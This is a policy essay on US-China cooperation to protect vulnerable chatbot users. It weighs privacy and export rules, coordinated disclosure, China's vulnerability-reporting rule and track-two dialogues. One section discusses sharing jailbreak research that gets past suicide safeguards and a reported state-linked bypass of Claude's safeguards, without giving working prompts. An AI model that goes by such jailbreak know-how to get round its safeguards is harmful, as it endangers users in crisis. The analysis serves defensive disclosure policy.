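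A joint venture in which ByteDance has only a minority stake has run TikTok's American service since January 2026, so TikTok is no longer a simple example of Chinese ownership. TikTok (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that NCMEC had offered to help both the American venture and the rest of the company improve their abuse reports. Both had reason to accept, since TikTok was among eight companies that sent 81 percent of the reports NCMEC received in 2025, and NCMEC has complained that such reports often lack useful detail, according to The Record.

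The closest precedent for sharing work on self-harm is Thrive, which Meta, Snap and TikTok launched with the Mental Health Coalition in September 2024, before the joint venture existed. According to Meta's head of safety (Davis 2024, *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online*), the companies began by exchanging hashes of graphic images and videos, and of content that promotes suicide or self-harm challenges. The hashes included no information about accounts or individuals. American companies and a Chinese-owned one therefore agreed to share data about suicide content without any talks between their governments.

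But Thrive's method would not work for most chatbot conversations, because a hash finds copies of the same file and a chatbot writes a new reply each time. If a companion app told a teenager that nobody would miss him, the hash of that message would probably never match another message. Chatbot companies would have to share descriptions of dangerous patterns instead, which takes more judgment and makes mistakes more likely.

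Lantern, another program for fighting child sexual abuse, shows that companies need much more caution when they share information about users. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals that companies shared that year. Most were web addresses or hashes, and only 6,941, or 0.7 percent, contained account information. But that information can matter a great deal. After Meta shared signals about a man suspected of distributing abuse images, the payments company Block found a network of 18 linked accounts.

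Companies must sign a legal agreement and complete yearly privacy training to stay in Lantern. Governments can't join, and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* says the coalition's staff will reject government requests for data whenever possible. A Chinese company could hardly promise the same under China's data-access laws. TikTok was not among the 12 companies that contributed regularly in 2024.

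When banks and payment companies first joined Lantern, they had a separate database and could receive signals but not send any. A similar arrangement could give Chinese chatbot companies lists of dangerous self-harm challenges without giving them access to information about American users.

### Privacy law, data-export rules and export controls

American law makes it very hard to give real conversations to a Chinese partner. The main obstacle is the Department of Justice's 2025 rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. Its 10,000-person limit for health data probably applies to conversations about suicide. L&E Global's *The DOJ Bulk Data Transfer Rule* gives a limit of 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, which could include the face scans that some age checks use. The count covers the previous 12 months, so a company can't avoid the rule by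 sending the same partner many small batches.

Keeping the data in the United States doesn't solve the problem either. As Simpson Thacher's *New Regulations Restrict Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data by China* (2025) explains, access includes the ability to read data through a computer system. An American company that paid a laboratory in Shanghai to study conversations on a server in California could therefore break the rule. The rule may also apply to hospitals, since Healthcare Law Insights (2026) warns that it can cover records that meet the anonymization standard in American health privacy law. The rule mainly covers commercial transactions, so an unpaid exchange between two universities might fall outside it, but few university lawyers would want to rely on that when sharing the records of suicidal teenagers.

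A second American law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, applies no matter how few people's data is involved. It bars data brokers from passing sensitive data to companies under Chinese control, and it treats information about anyone under 17 as sensitive. The law does not count a chatbot company as a broker if it collected the conversations itself, though it would count an intermediary that bought them. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) calls the definitions of covered data in both this law and the Justice Department's rule "incredibly far-reaching".

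China restricts transfers in the other direction. Under rules from 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year. Smaller transfers usually need a standard contract or a certification. Health information and any personal information about children under 14 count as sensitive. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If a Chinese companion app harmed a child in California and the company stored the conversation in Shanghai, California's investigators could face a long delay in getting it.

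Export controls are a smaller problem, at least for written material. China has restricted exports of some speech-recognition technology since 2020, which could affect a classifier that detects suicide risk from a caller's voice. The US export rules in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempt unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists journal articles, open conferences and unrestricted websites among the ways to qualify.

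Sharing material privately takes more checking than publishing it, especially if the recipient is on the Commerce Department's blacklist. An American hospital that wants a Chinese company to have its crisis guide can avoid most of that checking by first posting the guide on a public website.

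## Whether exchanging jailbreak research would help attackers

A public crisis guide is of no use to an attacker, but records of conversations in which a chatbot ignored the guide might be. To find out whether its safeguard for suicidal users works, a company has to test it against people who try to get around it, because some users in crisis do. When testers find a jailbreak, they learn how to protect these users but also how to get dangerous information out of the model.

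A jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about suicide methods may also get it to answer questions about pathogens or hacking, because developers often train a model to refuse many kinds of request in much the same way. It won't always work, since some developers add separate classifiers for biological weapons. But testers can't be sure until they try the jailbreak on those subjects, and most child-safety researchers have neither the expertise nor the permission to do that.

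Many failures to protect users involve no jailbreak. For example, a chatbot may miss an indirect hint of suicide or leave the hotline number out of its last reply. The two countries can describe such failures to each other with little worry, because the descriptions would not help anyone build a weapon. The dual-use problem concerns the smaller group of failures in which a user deliberately gets round a refusal.

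### What defenders and attackers could gain

Defenders in both countries have similar weaknesses to repair. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that some flaws affect many AI systems at once, so an American who finds one has probably learned something about Chinese models too. Each side can also test the other's models in a language their developers know less well. In Colville's experiment with Chinese chatbots, a trick that failed in Chinese worked in English on DeepSeek and Ernie. American chatbots may have the opposite problem, and Mandarin-speaking testers would be more likely to notice it.

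Openly released models strengthen the case for exchange, because American companion apps built on a Chinese model can inherit its weaknesses. An American tester may well find such a weakness before the Chinese developer does.

The main argument against exchange is that a government could keep the findings and use them in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used the model against about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. Such a group would want working jailbreaks from American researchers. It would want those that defeat suicide safeguards only because the same weakness might also get past other safeguards.

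Attackers can also use a jailbreak within minutes of learning it, while the developer has to reproduce the failure, retrain the model or add a filter, and check that the model hasn't started refusing ordinary questions. If the model is open, the repair doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

The balance between these arguments depends heavily on the chance of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American tester finds a weakness in a Chinese model, and that attackers have a 5 percent chance each month of finding it themselves. If the Chinese developer would take six months to find and repair it alone, attackers have about a 26 percent chance of finding it before the repair. A warning that led to a repair within one month would cut this to 5 percent. The warning would therefore reduce the danger unless it had more than about a 23 percent chance of leaking to attackers.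 A fair amount of carelessness would be tolerable at that threshold, but a law that sends every warning to an intelligence service would not.

### How software companies disclose flaws

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades, mostly through coordinated disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's vendor. The researcher commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details become public. The flaw also gets an identifier in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so everyone can refer to it by the same name. The deadline pressures a vendor that would rather ignore the report, and the delay keeps the details from attackers while the vendor works on the fix.

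The timing matters because attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. But Mosk's results suggest that more disclosure does not necessarily lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding software flaws. Relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not use it, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, and the number exploited did not change.

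This is good evidence for disclosing flaws through a system that also repairs them, but it provides little evidence about sharing unrepaired flaws. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

The American system relies on voluntary reporting to companies, but the US government does not tell vendors about every flaw its agencies find. Officials decide case by case, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. In 2017, attackers used an exploit leaked from the NSA to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals and hit universities in China. A Chinese official therefore has some reason to wonder what the US government would do with a list of weaknesses in Chinese models.

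### China's two-day rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must include the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The rule also forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix is available, and from giving them to any overseas organization other than the vendor. Mosk found that the government had not amended the rule by November 2026.

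Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarizes the rule's stated purpose as ensuring that vendors patch flaws promptly, release information about them responsibly and help users take precautions. This defensive aim is reasonable, since a government can't help protect a power company from a flaw the government doesn't know about. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule also covers flaws that no attacker knows about yet, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

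Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go. The ministry has to share them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency center, whose partners can read them through the center's database. Those partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a Chinese military contractor linked to the hack of an American health insurer. The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso think the agency almost certainly evaluates these flaws for offensive use.

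Most of this evidence concerns who can read the reports and doesn't connect a particular report to a particular attack. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had "likely" contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also found signs of bureaucratic trouble, since one of the older voluntary databases published fewer flaws after the rule took effect.

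Chinese companies have good reason to take the duty seriously. In late November 2021 an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that programs worldwide use to keep logs. The researcher followed coordinated disclosure by reporting the flaw privately to the volunteers who maintain Log4j. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry promptly, according to the Atlantic Council.

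Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warns that American companies with Chinese subsidiaries will struggle to both meet China's deadline and comply with American export rules on cybersecurity.

### How Microsoft now warns Chinese companies

Microsoft has had to decide how much to tell Chinese partners under this rule. It runs a program that gives security companies around the world early notice of flaws in its products, so that they can protect their customers before attackers learn of the flaws. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program in 2025. That July, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

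Microsoft blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state and investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. The timing looked suspicious because Microsoft had notified partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Beijing denied involvement. Microsoft never publicly established that a partner was responsible, and a spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". But the program had leaked before. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member of breaking its confidentiality agreement, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

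Microsoft kept the Chinese companies as partners but stopped giving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, to partners in countries that make them report flaws to the government. Under its current rules, Microsoft sends these partners general information six hours before it releases the fixes. Other partners can get technical guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones five days ahead. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details, but called cybersecurity a common challenge that countries should address through dialogue and cooperation.

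This arrangement is the most useful precedent for sharing jailbreak research, because the amount of detail shared depends on what the recipient's government can demand. Even an honest Chinese partner may have to give its government what it receives.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI developers have no system for reporting flaws as well organized as the one for software. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often did not know where to report it and had to fill in a different form for each company. Eight of the 12 channels involved some coordination with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

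American developers do exchange some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They share it privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they exchange. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, including how well the models resisted jailbreaks. No Chinese company took part in either effort.

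Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and security agencies at once. Because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, the tool doesn't keep one, and the researcher decides who receives each report. In principle, a researcher could send a report to DeepSeek. But most of the experts the team consulted work in North America and Europe, and none of the developers among them was Chinese. A US Senate bill introduced by Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, aims to improve how the country tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.

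China's two-day rule may not cover jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as harmful responses to adversarial prompts look like software vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. A reply that encourages suicide, however harmful, doesn't let anyone break into a computer. But Chinese law need not follow the CVE definition, and Chinese agencies are already collecting flaws in AI software. On April 2, 2026, the Ministry of State Security's vulnerability database reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). After what happened to Alibaba, a cautious Chinese company might report a serious jailbreak just in case, and American researchers should probably assume that it will.

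### Four grades of exchange

Nobody appears to have published a scale for sharing jailbreak research on user protection, but Microsoft's approach suggests one. The table lists material from least to most risky.

| Grade | What the other side receives | Value to an attacker | Does user protection need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | How often a safeguard failed, by model and language | Very low | Yes |
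| Categories of failure | A general description of when it fails | Low | Yes |
| Repaired test sets | Conversations that used to defeat it and no longer do | Some | Often |
| Unrepaired examples | Conversations that still defeat it | High | Rarely, and only the affected developer |

An attacker could use failure rates to find the weakest model, but anyone can do that by trying a few, and US government researchers already publish such figures. Failure rates also help developers see where their safeguards need work. A Chinese company that learned its safeguard failed four times as often in English as in Chinese would know to hire English-speaking clinicians, even without seeing the test conversations.

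A developer that knows the general category of a failure knows where to look for it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published findings that safeguards can weaken late in long conversations. More detailed descriptions carry more risk, because a sufficiently exact description of a weakness amounts to instructions for exploiting it. People who want official talks on catastrophic risks already disagree about how much detail to share. Knight and Singer would exclude exact prompts, while Chan would share some.

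Test sets of repaired failures would let each side check that those failures have not returned. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly developing test datasets carries limited risk, while joint testing exercises may require giving the other side privileged access to models, and that access could be abused. They also cite early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A Chinese developer could run its model in one and learn its score without seeing the questions, but not seeing them would make the failures harder to repair.

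It is hard to decide when a jailbreak has been fixed. A software patch normally closes the flaw it targets, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still fail on a slightly different one, and a jailbreak that no longer works on ChatGPT may work on another company's model. Before sharing a test set, researchers would have to try it on the other leading models, including open ones. Some old copies of models will always be vulnerable, but this matters less than it seems for catastrophic risks, because an attacker with a model as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's R1-0528 hardly needs a new method.

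The person most likely to misuse a published self-harm jailbreak is a user in crisis. A jailbreak that the big companies have patched could still get suicide methods out of a small companion app. Researchers should therefore share test sets of patched jailbreaks privately with developers and clinicians, even though publishing them would simplify the export-control questions. China's rule also prohibits publishing proof-of-concept code, and if it covers jailbreaks at all, a patched jailbreak might count as such code.

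Some tests should stay out of the exchange. Testing whether a companion chatbot will engage in sexual role-play with a child can produce illegal material, and Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting such evidence may be a crime. The two sides could still exchange failure rates from these tests.

Developers can mostly protect vulnerable users without exchanging jailbreaks that have not yet been fixed. Protecting these users depends far more on recognizing distress and responding well than on resisting clever attacks, and the first two grades cover most of what a developer would need to learn from a foreign partner. Research on weapons and cyberattacks is different because the user is often an adversary and the newest successful attack may be the most important thing to know.

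The exception is a failure that is putting people in danger now. If an American clinician found that a simple request made Talkie give suicide methods to teenagers, it would be wrong to wait for a repaired test set. The clinician could tell MiniMax privately and set a deadline for fixing it, as researchers do with software vulnerabilities. The Chinese government might see the report, but it could do little harm with a weakness that affected only Talkie's self-harm safeguard. Before the clinician sent the report, specialists would have to check that the same request didn't also defeat American models' safeguards against weapons or hacking. If it did, they should warn the American developers first and give MiniMax only a general description until those models were repaired. MiniMax could use that description to restrict replies about suicide methods, even if this made Talkie refuse some harmless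 questions.

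## What unofficial dialogues between the two countries have achieved

An American clinician could report a flaw to MiniMax in one email, but comparing methods over several years would take regular meetings. American and Chinese experts already meet regularly about AI, mostly without their governments. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such "track-two" dialogues between China and the West. The best-known ones deal with war, weapons, trade or loss of control over AI, and almost nobody in them seems to have discussed children or people in crisis.

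### How a track-two dialogue works

In each country, a think tank or university usually chooses the delegation. Former officials are useful because they know what a government might accept and whom to call afterward.

Foundations often fund unofficial dialogues. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and the delegations met in neutral countries (Hass and Kahl, 2024, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). A sponsor may also take part. When the Hong Kong foundation CUSEF supported a dialogue in Beijing on nuclear security and AI, its president moderated several panels.

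Participants normally speak off the record. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people are more candid when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Privacy also helps governments. David Edelman of MIT, a former official who takes part in the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and can take up an idea or walk away from it. He added that people in government rarely have time to work out an idea in such detail themselves.

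The clearest account of how results from unofficial dialogues reach officials concerns US-China military talks, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR that the Americans used track-two meetings to float ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on what subjects. They then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

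Results can also reach officials in more ordinary ways. Some American delegations meet senior Chinese officials on the same trip, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry.

### The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue

CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. More than 30 people attended the thirteenth, in Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), they discussed AI and nuclear weapons and how to sort AI risks into tiers, and worked through scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. Three months later, more than 40 people met in Munich and discussed loss of control and misuse again, along with biological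 security (CISS, 2026).

The two sides have published research reports and three reports on terminology. Terminology matters because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree to promote it while meaning different things.

CISS drew on the dialogue for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five essays published in June 2026. The essays cover AI safety, possible areas of cooperation, artificial general intelligence, military uses and disinformation. None deals with minors, self-harm or companion chatbots. Dong Ting, who wrote the essay on disinformation, says that even this subject has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries and usually comes up as an accusation. Disinformation can inflame a crisis between governments within hours,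 so if experts on international security have barely discussed it, it's not surprising that they haven't discussed how to protect lonely teenagers.

The organizers wanted to discuss AI in national security and invited people who knew that subject. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, was a senior Pentagon official under Biden. A delegation like this has no particular reason to bring up how chatbots respond to users in crisis, and would not have much to say if the other side did.

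### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, so they are broader than a US-China exchange. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. It was meant partly to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

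The participants publish a statement after each meeting. In the first, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they observed that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters. They were thinking of misinformation and of terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, but this is also a problem for suicidal users. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, for example that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. They met in Venice later that year and in Shanghai in 2025, where they again called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design.

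At the fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, the signatories warned that within a year, people with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They called on states to coordinate against such attacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

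None of these statements has user protection as a main subject. The scientists came together to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, and a chatbot mishandling one conversation is far less severe. They could still help, because many of them understand how models detect that they are being tested, which anyone writing simulated crisis conversations needs to know.

### The digital economy dialogue

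The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations works with the China-U.S. Green Fund to run the dialogue closest to consumer products. Its eighth round took place in Beijing from October 28 to 31, 2025. The delegates' agreed text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), covers semiconductors, AI and wireless networks. The delegates asked both governments to start talks on AI safety and thought it more realistic to make the two countries' testing methods compatible than to write uniform standards.

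The participants came closest to discussing children when they talked about AI in education. They wanted to avoid both banning it outright and letting students use it without limits, and the same choice arises with teenagers and companion chatbots. But they didn't mention companion chatbots or self-harm, even though California had passed its chatbot law that same month.

The choice of delegates probably explains why. The list has 16 Chinese and eight American participants, including semiconductor executives, investors, an insurance executive and a director of an airline's digital subsidiary. Nobody is listed as a clinician, a child-safety specialist or an employee of a company that makes chatbots.

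The delegates suggested a separate dialogue about commercial uses of AI, including "best practices around AI safety and trust", and wanted AI companies to take part. User protection would fit there better than in any existing dialogue. Xiao Qian, a Chinese delegate who is also a leading figure in the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue, in September 2026 called child protection perhaps the least politically sensitive subject for official talks. Xiao would be well placed to suggest it for the new dialogue.

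### The track 1.5 meeting in Beijing

The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, launched the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in 2023. At the third dialogue, on August 25, 2026, Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of Richard Nixon and a board member of the Nixon Foundation, said that "there are many things with AI that we can agree on" and gave preventing it from harming children as an example, according to China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026).

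This may be the only published remark about protecting children from AI in any of the four series. It is also some evidence that Chinese participants in the debate are not the only ones to have suggested the subject. But Cox mentioned it alongside farming and food security as common ground in a general conversation about the relationship, and no proposal seems to have followed. The meeting's official agenda was political trust, trade, and cooperation on AI and other technologies, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese government agencies and local authorities attended, but the party department that co-hosts the dialogue handles relations with foreign political parties and does not regulate chatbots.

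The published results of these meetings do not mention self-harm, though someone may have raised it, since most of what participants say stays private.

### Whether the dialogues led to official action

The most often cited success is the November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in track-two talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". The timing is consistent with his account, since the Tsinghua-Brookings group had by then been looking for common limits on military AI for five years.

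Official diplomacy could explain the agreement too. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, note that the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. American officials publicly urged China to follow and hoped for agreement soon after the Geneva talks of May 2024. The unofficial meetings may have helped Chinese experts understand the American proposal and explain it at home. But "only possible" is a strong claim from a participant, and it would need support from the Chinese officials who made the decision. The presidents' agreement also influenced the unofficial talks, since the experts in Dubai used it as the starting point for their own discussion of nuclear weapons.

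The evidence linking unofficial dialogues to the official talks of 2026 is mostly that their agendas were similar. The digital economy delegates asked for talks on compatible testing methods in October 2025, and a year later Bessent said the governments expected to exchange practices for testing models. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also publicly proposed reviving the official dialogue in January 2026. In February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to Concordia AI. This suggests that experts had made the idea familiar in Beijing before the presidents took it up. It doesn't show that they caused the decision, because almost everyone who wanted talks proposed testing as a subject, and a series of alarming cyber incidents gave both governments their own reasons to hold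 talks.

The official Geneva talks in May 2024 are evidence against unofficial dialogue having a strong effect. The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, yet Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Beran's account of the military talks is more convincing than either AI example because it describes officials who took specific ideas into a dialogue and brought them back to a negotiation.

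### What the critics say

Chinese delegates to the digital economy dialogue acknowledged that their country's retaliatory controls on rare earths could reduce its market share, which is not a typical government talking point. Even so, there are some grounds for the common suspicion that Chinese participants can only repeat their government's position. In the June collection, Xiao Qian calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington but for nothing comparable in Beijing, and CISS openly accepts commissions from ministries. But a participant with no connection to the government, though freer to speak, would be less able to get anyone in Beijing to listen.

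American participants can have the opposite problem. Kahl and Hass both served Democratic presidents, so Trump's officials may give their advice little weight. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in an economic dialogue that covers AI, told NPR that such meetings need some support from both governments. He thinks they can gain time and lay groundwork, but can't make up for a lack of leadership.

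People who spend years in these meetings may also become too hopeful about them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety work to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. All 13 people were Kimmel's own contacts or came through referrals, so the poll is only suggestive. The former officials had seen many negotiations fail, so their ratings are probably the better guide to what governments will do.

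Another complaint is that participants don't know enough about the technology. Camp and Bachman write that most dialogues draw on people from foreign policy and the military, with too few engineers and company experts. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they work at Sandia, an American national laboratory, and recommend a key role for such laboratories. But the Chinese side has noticed the same gap. In CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Chinese participants, including an Alibaba researcher, discussed whether track two is "merely talking" and what companies could add from first-hand experience. The complaint doesn't apply to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose members include some of the world's best-known computer scientists.

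### Who should attend a dialogue on user protection

A dialogue on user protection would need almost entirely different people. The table suggests where each side might find them.

| Participants | American examples | Chinese examples | What they could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis clinicians | Authors of the *DistressBench* conversations | Staff of the Hangzhou hotline | Which replies help, and which make a person stop talking |
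| Child-safety staff | Character.AI | MiniMax | How children get around age checks |
| Product engineers | OpenAI | ByteDance | What a chatbot can detect and remember |
| Regulators | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Provincial internet regulators | What companies report, and whether alerts reach parents |

Each group would correct the others. A clinician might want a trained person to join every conversation about suicide, and an engineer from ByteDance could say how many people that would take on a busy night. The engineer might then propose an automatic message to the user's parents, and the clinician could describe what happens when the user is in danger from them.

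Clinicians and academic researchers would do better to meet alone at first, because of the legal and political risks for the companies. They could send the companies written questions and invite company staff once there was something specific to discuss. Regulators could join at that stage too, which would make it a track 1.5 dialogue. The American regulators would have to come mainly from the states, which write the chatbot rules.

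Chinese hospitals would probably want permission before joining even an unofficial exchange. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan, speaking at Brookings in October, stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China". Chan was arguing for official talks, but a sentence about children in a joint statement could also reassure a hospital director who is afraid of attracting attention. The US government could help by asking the public what the AI talks should cover, which Kimmel recommends and which the government has already done for a new US-China trade board. Parents' groups and hospitals could then ask for user protection without waiting for an invitation.

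The first meeting could borrow the scenario exercises from Dubai. Each delegation would get the same invented case, such as a 15-year-old who announces a suicide plan late at night, and would write down what the chatbot should say and whom the company should contact. Comparing the answers would quickly show whether the two sides disagree about the reply, about contacting the parents, or only about wording. The delegations would also need a glossary like the one the security experts wrote, since "guardian", "dependence" and "crisis" could cause as much confusion as 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". Singapore would be a sensible place to meet because it is neutral and researchers at its media regulator have already tested companion chatbots with characters who may speak Mandarin.

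This group would need less secrecy than the security experts. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that experts discussing advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their country's models can do. Clinicians comparing chatbots' replies to a suicidal teenager are unlikely to do either. They would have to protect patients' identities and avoid sharing working jailbreaks, but they could publish most of their conclusions. A foundation with no stake in a chatbot company should fund the group, because parents will reasonably distrust advice on companion apps if the apps' makers have paid for it.

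Their results would also be easier to put into practice. Advice on nuclear weapons has no effect until a president accepts it, whereas a company can change its chatbot's replies within a week and a state agency can revise its guidance without asking Washington. After a year, the organizers could check whether any product had changed and whether it did better on a new set of test conversations, which is a simpler test than the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue has ever had.

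The people best suited to discuss protecting users don't negotiate about weapons, so they are poorly placed to carry progress over into security talks. Adding security experts would connect the two subjects, but it would also make hospitals and parents wonder what the meetings were for. A better compromise would be to invite one or two researchers who test models for both harm to users and security risks. They could take what they learned about testing into the other dialogues without turning meetings about children into preparation for arms control talks.

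## Earlier cooperation between rivals on narrow safety questions

During the Cold War, the United States worked with the Soviet Union on locks for nuclear weapons, measuring nuclear tests, and vaccines. It later worked with China on toy safety. Each case offers some evidence of what rivals will share, what they hold back, and whether they go on to cooperate on harder subjects.

The sample is biased because people write more about cooperation that happened than about cooperation nobody attempted. The case of the nuclear locks is a useful exception because it also includes countries that the United States refused to help or gave only limited help.

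### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody, including a rogue officer or a thief, can arm the weapon without the code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces kept some of the weapons on their own aircraft with few American guards.

Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan that was meant partly for Moscow. The Americans shared the idea but kept the designs secret, and because they asked for nothing in return, they didn't need to negotiate.

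The speech's effect is hard to judge. The Soviet Union did put locks on its weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons for keeping tight control and had long stored many warheads apart from their missiles. In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, with each side deciding what improvements it needed.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with later American decisions about China, Pakistan and Russia. He explains the decisions by how complex the technology is. An engineer who hears that a bomb can have a coded lock can probably design a simple one. More advanced systems depend on practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together, which requires trust between them and may expose how the weapon works.

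American and Chinese weapons scientists met in the 1990s, but the United States did not share its lock technology with China. The meetings stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. After the September 11 attacks, the United States paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites but did not hand over the locks. American lawyers worried that sharing them would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

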